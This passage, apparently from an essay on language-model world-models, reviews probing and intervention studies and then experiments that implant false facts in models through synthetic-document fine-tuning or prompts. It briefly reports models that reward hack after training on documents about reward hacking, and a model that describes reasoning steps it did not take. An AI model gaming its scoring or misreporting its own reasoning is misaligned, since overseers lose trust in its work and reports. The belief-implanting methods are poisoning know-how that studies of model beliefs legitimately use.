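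The second kind of model also made better long-range predictions. So it had a coherent model of the orbits, though not the one the earlier researchers were looking for. These results come from probes, without interventions, so they don't prove that either network calculates with the quantities the probes recovered. But they do suggest that finding no Newtonian law in a network is different from finding no world-model.

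### Do separately trained networks agree?

The orbit experiments suggest that good predictors don't always end up with the same picture of the world. Two networks learned to predict the motion of the same planets, but one represented forces most accurately and the other represented ellipses. If this can happen with something as simple as one planet orbiting a sun, it could happen with much of what people talk about.

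There is also evidence that language models and image models come to represent things in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues checked whether the pictures closest together in an image model had captions that were also close together in a language model. The overlap was larger for more capable language models, even though these had learned from text. They propose that networks converge because they all learn from the same underlying reality. But the best overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and nobody knows how much of the gap is noise.

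The agreement is much closer in Othello. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models with different designs and found that they learned similar features of the board. But every Othello model has to track the same 64 squares to predict legal moves. The taxi models had the same streets to learn but were trained on different samples of routes, and the quality of their maps varied greatly.

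Convergence therefore seems to depend on whether the training data and the task leave only one good way to predict. This bears more directly on whether machines can share a picture of the world with one another than on whether they share one with people. Two models trained on much of the same internet may agree because they learned the same mistakes.

### A scene, or an answer on demand

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, gave early evidence that a network's activity records the whole scene when it processes a message like Ana's. They used probes to read the states of objects from the activity of two language models as a text described changes to them. Editing that activity changed how the models continued the text. But one of their two datasets was the test about beakers of coloured liquid, in which Kim and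 Schuster later found shortcuts. A probe that reports a beaker's starting state will often be right about its current state too.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt read whole statements from a model's internal activity. For a text such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", this means recovering who has which job as well as the names and jobs themselves. They found a part of the activity in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" more than "physicist", and used it to match people with jobs. Probes trained on simple sentences also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes sometimes recovered the information in the text even when the model answered wrongly, for instance because of gender bias, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to record that information.

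Nothing changes in these stories, however. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied what happens when objects move, using Kim and Schuster's seven boxes. Their texts end with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to supply the contents. The researchers tested whether a model updates the whole scene after each sentence or collects only the information it needs for Box 1 at the end.

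To find out, they trained two sets of probes on the activity at the final "the". One set predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether an object was in the box the question asked about. For CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3 for the whole scene but reached nearly 0.9 for the relevant box. The first task is harder, since guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.12, compared with about 0.5 on the second. Even allowing for this, the final activity clearly contained much more information about Box 1 than about the other six.

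Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model worked through the changes to Box 1 one at a time, layer by layer. If it did, early layers should hold the box's earlier contents and later layers its final contents. They found no such order. The model seems to collect the relevant changes all at once when it reaches the question.

This method makes sense for a network that can use information from every earlier token. If "key" and "drawer" already carry matching information at their own places in the text, the network doesn't have to copy the whole scene into the last vector. A linear probe at one position could also miss a record spread over many positions or stored in a more complicated form. But Tang and colleagues also looked for updated box contents in the sentences that describe the changes, and didn't find them there either.

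### The removal tag

When a text describes an object being taken out of a box, the object's name is still in the text, so the network has to treat that object differently. Tang and colleagues found that it marks removed objects with a kind of tag, a pattern of activity that makes the object's name a less likely answer later.

Probes could read this tag in two places, at the object's name and at the box number. Erasing it at the object's name made the model list the removed object again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The tag at the object's name marks the object as gone without specifying which box it was removed from. Yet the probe was more accurate at the box number, so a researcher who relied on probes alone would probably have concluded that the network keeps its record there.

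In the original boxes task this method does no harm, since each object appears only once and removing it from one box removes it from the scene. It should fail, though, whenever the same word turns up again. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases and measured how often the object wrongly disappeared from the answer:

| What happens in the text | Right answer | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
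|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction says to remove it from Box 0 | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the pill from Box 0 | Box 3 still has its pill | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first case is a little unfair, because a person might also suspect a mistake and take the hat out of Box 3. The second case is fair, because nobody who pictured two pills in two boxes would think both were gone after taking one out. Erasing the tag brought the object back in about 60% to 75% of the failures of the first two kinds, so the tag was causing many of them.

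These results count against the idea that the models build a full situation model as they read. They don't rule out a weaker form, since the models do represent a box's contents when a question requires it, and people also leave out much of what they read. The models in the study are old, and they had to answer without writing out steps. A model that writes "Box 3 still has its pill" as it works can look that up later, though the record is then in its text and not only in its activity.

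The Othello network, by contrast, keeps the whole board up to date. This is probably because almost any square can affect which moves are legal, so each prediction depends on the whole board. In ordinary text, most of the scene is irrelevant to predicting the next word. Training may therefore teach a network to keep track of as much of a situation as it usually needs for its predictions, and to work out the rest when asked.

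### Who is writing

Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that networks also represent the writer. On this view, a language model has no single viewpoint of its own, because its training text comes from millions of people who contradict one another. But a single text usually has one writer, whose beliefs and aims the network can infer, as Merrill and colleagues also suggested.

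In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of product reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. The training reviews were unlabelled, so the network had learned to represent the writer's opinion because this helped it predict the words.

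An attitude to a blender is much simpler than a picture of the world, so the review network is good evidence for Andreas's general idea but weak evidence that a network can represent Ana's beliefs about her key. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It examined how a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters handles stories in which two characters each change an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The network links each character, object and state through markers of the order in which the text mentions them. If one character can see the other, the network uses further information to add what the first character saw to what she believes. Intervening on these links changed the network's answers as expected.

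So there is some evidence that language models keep separate records of what different characters believe, at least in short stories with a fixed form. But the text of those stories describes what the characters do. Ana's message doesn't describe her as someone with beliefs, so a network that models her has to infer them from what she chose to say, which the experiments on characters don't test.

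### From mechanisms to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three levels of understanding. A network reaches the first, *conceptual* understanding, when one internal direction responds to the same thing in many forms. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. After they strengthened it, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

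At the second level, called *state-of-the-world* understanding, a network connects concepts into facts and may update them, as the Othello network does. At the third, called *principled* understanding, it replaces many separate facts with a rule.

Their main example of the third level is a small network trained to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from zero when they reach 113. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had come to represent each number n as an angle of 360° × n/113. To add 55 and 71, it combines 175.2° and 226.2° to get 401.4°. This is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13, which is correct because 55 + 71 = 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

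This is a real discovery of a rule, but Newman's objection still applies because the angles would fit positions on a wheel with 113 teeth equally well.

Large models rarely rely on one neat mechanism. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare them to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the answer is about 92, the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one.

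People who can explain a method can usually use it, but a language model may explain a method correctly and still fail to apply it. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", and then correctly said that those words don't rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that such a model may have a mechanism that represents the rule correctly but doesn't control what the model writes. Another interpretation is that the model only appears to understand.

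They therefore define understanding by what produces an answer. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if mechanisms that fit the relevant structure of the subject apply correctly to that case and control the output. Understanding has more *depth* when the mechanisms are more accurate and general, and more *hold* when they determine the output more reliably. The taxi model trained on random routes has a deep understanding of Manhattan's streets, but its hold weakens on long rides.

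Researchers found similar evidence in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her side, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its activity represented preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the description never named, though it could also have learned that the words for these symptoms often occur together. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model suggested checking for decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The model had used something the text left unstated, as Ben did when he worked out that the blue box is empty.

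Researchers can test claims of understanding under this definition by looking for the mechanism. Without that check, a model's defenders could explain away a failure by saying that the right mechanism was there but lost control. In the taxi model, researchers found a map and improved the model's routes by strengthening its representation of where it was on the map. They found no comparable map in the models trained on shortest routes. Claims about the largest current models are harder to refute, because nobody has traced more than a small part of what happens inside them.

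The definition also allows two minds to share a picture while working differently. Ben may find 95 by carrying the one, and the model by combining two rough answers, but both can represent the same sum. Whether they share anything more depends on what else each can do with it. Someone who carries the one and gets 85 can usually tell which step went wrong, but the model explains its answer by describing steps it didn't take.

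### Turning activity into sentences

A model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to translate its activity into words without relying on it. One simple method, the *logit lens*, treats the activity of a middle layer as if it came from the last one, which gives the words the network would predict if it stopped there. Beckmann and Queloz note that the predictions usually improve gradually from layer to layer. But the method produces only likely next words, so it might show "drawer" without showing whether the network represents the key as being there, or Ana as believing it is.

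Newer methods describe a model's internal activity in whole sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to take in another model's activity and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which facts to look for. The trained models could sometimes report information that the other model had learned in further training and that wasn't in the text it was processing.

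However, it is easy to trust a fluent answer too much, because the translating model is itself a language model and can fill gaps with good guesses. If the activity shows only that a text mentions a key and some furniture, the translating model might still produce "the key is in the drawer", even if the first model never recorded where the key was. Stories with unlikely outcomes help, because a guess will then usually be wrong. Even a correct translation, like a correct probe, doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers still have to change the activity that the sentence describes and check whether the model then predicts that Ben will look somewhere else.

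## Experiments that teach language models new or false claims

Researchers can test whether a language model adopts a belief by giving it a claim and seeing what changes. They mostly use false claims, because a model that outputs a true claim may have learned it earlier. They can train the model on the claim or put it in the prompt.

### Baking cakes at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to make a language model treat 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, which is usually about 350°F. They had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where 450°F is standard. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained (*fine-tuned*) Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They did the same for 23 other false claims, ranging from invented details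 of recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

A model might learn to output "450°F" without connecting it to anything else. The researchers therefore gave the models tasks that depend on the temperature only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The fine-tuned models usually answered consistently with the false claims, except for the most absurd claims.

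The researchers also challenged the models. One had learned the false claim that Kansas voters narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when 59% voted against it. Even when told that its recent training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, it answered that the amendment had passed. The models also maintained most of the false claims through a four-turn argument with another model. Giving Qwen 3 32B more time to reason made almost no difference, and it rarely changed its position partway through its reasoning.

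Claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked for criticism of a text that stated it. The model apparently still had a record of the true law, and the kind of question affected which law it used.

Slocum and colleagues looked for evidence inside the models by training a probe to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. The probe classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. The probes picked out most of the false claims, but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. A detectable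 difference does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the false claims. The invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal web pages do, and a probe might detect that.

Training worked better when the model had already considered the false claim more probable. This resembles the finding of Vorms and colleagues that people seem to encode implausible statements as false from the start. But Ben can learn something after Ana tells him once, while the model typically adopted a claim only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The documents also had to vary. After training on paraphrases of a single description, the model could answer direct questions in line with the claim, but the claim had much less effect on its answers to related questions.

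### The capital of France is Berlin

A model can also learn a false answer without using it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on short statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. Afterwards, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

The researchers then used the models' answers in a game. A simple program has to find a country's capital among eight cards. It gives the model seven questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The program picked the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the false capital won 99.4% of the direct tests but only 2.8% of the games. The program found the true capital in 88.4% of those games.

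The program can correct a stray answer, so the false capital wins only if several answers favour it. But the gap also appears in single answers. The smallest model always preferred the false capital in direct tests, yet on a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false one's side on only 42.4% of boards. These models seem to have learned something closer to a sentence than to a fact about France. Slocum's models probably did better because their documents described a whole world in which the claim was true.

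Tian and Rizoiu also tried to reverse the effects of the false training by retraining one model on the true capitals. The model then preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program found the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking at random. A model that received the same correction without the earlier false training scored 88.4%.

The program picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the model was no longer acting as if it were true. It therefore only superficially resembles the people who went on trusting bogus test scores after the experimenters had exposed them. Its answers to this kind of question had become nearly useless. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

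Their other experiment gives a better parallel with human memory. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts stated the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. People also tend to remember the gist of a story after forgetting the exact figures.

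Even when a model learns true facts, it may fail to combine them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models that could recall single facts with 97% accuracy. A model might know who someone's closest friend is and when that friend was born, yet be unable to say when the person's closest friend was born without writing out the steps. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), earlier research found that models were better at combining two facts when they had learned one of them in pretraining. That may be why a new baking temperature can affect a model's estimate that relies on what it already knew about ovens.

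A claim can pass all of Slocum's behavioural tests and still not work as a belief should. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The model then endorsed this view and defended it when challenged. But when it later learned to reward hack, it began to misbehave in other ways, as if it had learned that it was a system that breaks rules. This did not happen when the prompts in that later training included a statement that reward hacking was acceptable.

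### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, stating that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. Some warnings even listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened the models' acceptance of the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers showed a model such a document and asked whether the document was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as false.

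This seems to strongly support a Spinozan view of language models, in which they learn a claim without retaining its label. People did better in Nadarevic and Bell's experiment, where they remembered "false" badges about as well as "true" ones.

However, the way training works offers a simpler explanation. If a document states that cakes bake at 450°F, the training penalty falls when the model makes "450" more likely, whatever the warning at the top says. Training doesn't reward the model for storing the warning with the claim. When someone later asks about cakes, the warning isn't in the prompt, and the changed weights still make "450" more likely.

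One kind of label did work, an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that began with this instruction, and once they removed it, the models went back to the true answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the models play a role but not how they normally answer. If a model can already produce the false answers by following the instruction, fine-tuning puts less pressure on it to change in other ways.

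Training on false claims can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models fine-tuned on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, and from newly invented ones, such as the "Ondari River".

### Learning which sources to trust

Predicting text gives a model some reason to keep track of which texts are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows why with a toy world in which statements come in pairs. In some pairs both statements are true, and in the rest both are random. Suppose half the pairs are of each kind and there are ten possible answers to every question. Before reading anything, a model should expect the second statement to be true with probability

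0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

If the first statement is false, the pair must be random, so the probability drops to 0.1. A model that detects that the first statement is false can therefore predict the second one better. Networks trained in this toy world come to represent true and false statements differently, as large language models do.

Models can also learn to rely more on some sources than others, as Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises the finding as models absorbing more from a source if other training data confirm what that kind of source says, and less if the data contradict it.

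This is consistent with the failure of Slocum's warnings. In the work on sources, accounting for a source's reliability helped the model predict other training text. The warnings were only announcements, and using them didn't help the model predict anything.

### City 50337

A model can also come to represent a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance and direction from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away, such as how far City 50337 is from Sydney. They then asked which country each city is in and what people eat there. The models did consistently better than chance, though nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned France or food.

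In similar experiments, models trained on single coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, and the model failed completely on some functions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) repeated the city and function tests on copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and found that the ability could appear and disappear from one copy to another.

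Later studies found that models can draw conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that produced the sentence "The code I write is insecure" after researchers trained it to write insecure code. Another learned to give nineteenth-century bird names and began to answer other questions as if it were living then. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues made a model reward hack more or less often by training it on documents that merely discussed whether the model Claude does so.

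These results are the best evidence that training can put information into something like a world-model. To infer from distances that people in City 50337 eat French food, a model has to connect the new name with what it already represents about Paris. The results also show how little this kind of learning resembles communication, since nobody had told the model that City 50337 was Paris.

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, instead of training it on them, and didn't let it reason in writing. It did worse on every task than it had after training, and it essentially failed the city task. Newer models are better at using information in a prompt, but *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even GPT-5 and Gemini models didn't completely solve a task that required working out an unfamiliar structure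 from the prompt and then using it.

### When a prompt contradicts what the model learned

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital. In 2021, researchers found that models often gave the answer they had learned, but later models usually follow the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports tests in which four of five models followed a single supplied text at least 94% of the time. It also cites evidence that even an irrelevant passage, such as one about medieval poetry before a question about a film, can make models drop a correct answer they had given without it.

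But a reader can follow a text without believing it, as a pupil does when answering questions about a novel. *Task Matters* (2025) therefore separated tasks that require the model's own knowledge from tasks that require the passage. When the task required their own knowledge, models were misled less by implausible passages than by plausible ones. When it required the passage, plausibility made little difference. So models' answers, like people's, depend partly on what the task requires.

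The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' answers were harder to shift on facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, than on stable facts, even though changeable facts seem the easiest to update.

When a language model is given two texts that disagree, their sources affect which one it favors. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they ranked kinds of source in much the same order of credibility. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. An ideal hearer would ignore the repetition, since a source that repeats itself adds no evidence.

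*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and varied how reliable the prompt said the source was. The table gives the rate at which each model followed the wrong answer:

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

Gemma's 58.6% isn't necessarily a fault, because it makes sense to give weight to a source that is right nine times out of ten. A clearer test uses sources that deserve no trust. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt describes a predictor that picks the right one of four options with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. By Bayes's theorem, its choice should multiply the odds of the chosen option against any other by

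r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r).

At r = 0.9 this is 27. At r = 0.25 it is 1, so the prediction should have no effect, and at r = 0 the prediction should rule the option out. Yet a Gemma model and a Qwen model both shifted towards the predicted option even when the prompt gave the predictor's reliability as 25% or 0%. They seem to be influenced by a claim simply because it appears in the prompt. This behaviour is closer to the Spinozan view than a perfectly rational hearer's would be, though a shift in probability is far weaker than belief.

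### "The text says" and "it is so"

Sutradhar and Roger tested more directly whether a model separates what a prompt states from what is true. They put false claims in a labelled part of the prompt and asked Qwen3-8B related questions. On one set of 80 claims, the model went along with the claim in 30% of its answers. It usually attributed the claim to the prompt, with wording like "the provided facts state", and went along with the claim without attributing it in only 8% of all its answers.

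They also used a refinement of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's middle layers. These words appeared more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. The model seems to have represented the claim as false while processing it.

Slocum and colleagues also found that models abandoned prompted claims when challenged. A model whose prompt asserted the false Kansas result repeated it at first, then gave the true result when they told it that the text contained a false belief. But their ordinary truth probe classed prompted claims as true, which seems to contradict Sutradhar and Roger's result.

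The two studies used different models and prompts. Slocum and colleagues used the most effective of 20 prompts written to be as convincing as possible, while Sutradhar and Roger simply stated the claim. The ordinary probe may also detect what the current text presents as true rather than what the model would otherwise answer. The stricter probes support this explanation, because they distinguished prompted falsehoods from real facts.

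The separation is weaker when the source looks authoritative. Slocum and colleagues presented the same false description in several ways, and it swayed models most when it seemed to come from a web search. True descriptions presented this way also did a lot to overcome claims that training had implanted.

Training can remove most of the separation. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false claims, each with its claim stated first in the labelled part of the prompt. When they tested it with simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that used the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 claims, and to 86% after 10,000. The internal signs of falsehood also largely disappeared. Under pressure, the model still abandoned the new claims more easily than claims implanted by ordinary fine-tuning. But the result shows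 that keeping track of a claim's source depends on training and does not follow automatically from understanding the claim.

### Reading and training

The same model can thus look Cartesian when it reads a false claim in a prompt and Spinozan when it is trained on one. We can't learn much from either result about the half-second after a person understands a sentence. Gilbert's students read each claim once, and he wanted to know whether they had accepted it before they could reject it. Fine-tuning has no such moment, because it never requires the model to judge a claim.

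Reading a prompt is more like what the students did, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If Ben doubts what Ana tells him, he can later remember both the claim and his doubt. To remember either later, a language model depends on whatever note the harness saves, and the note may record the claim without the doubt.
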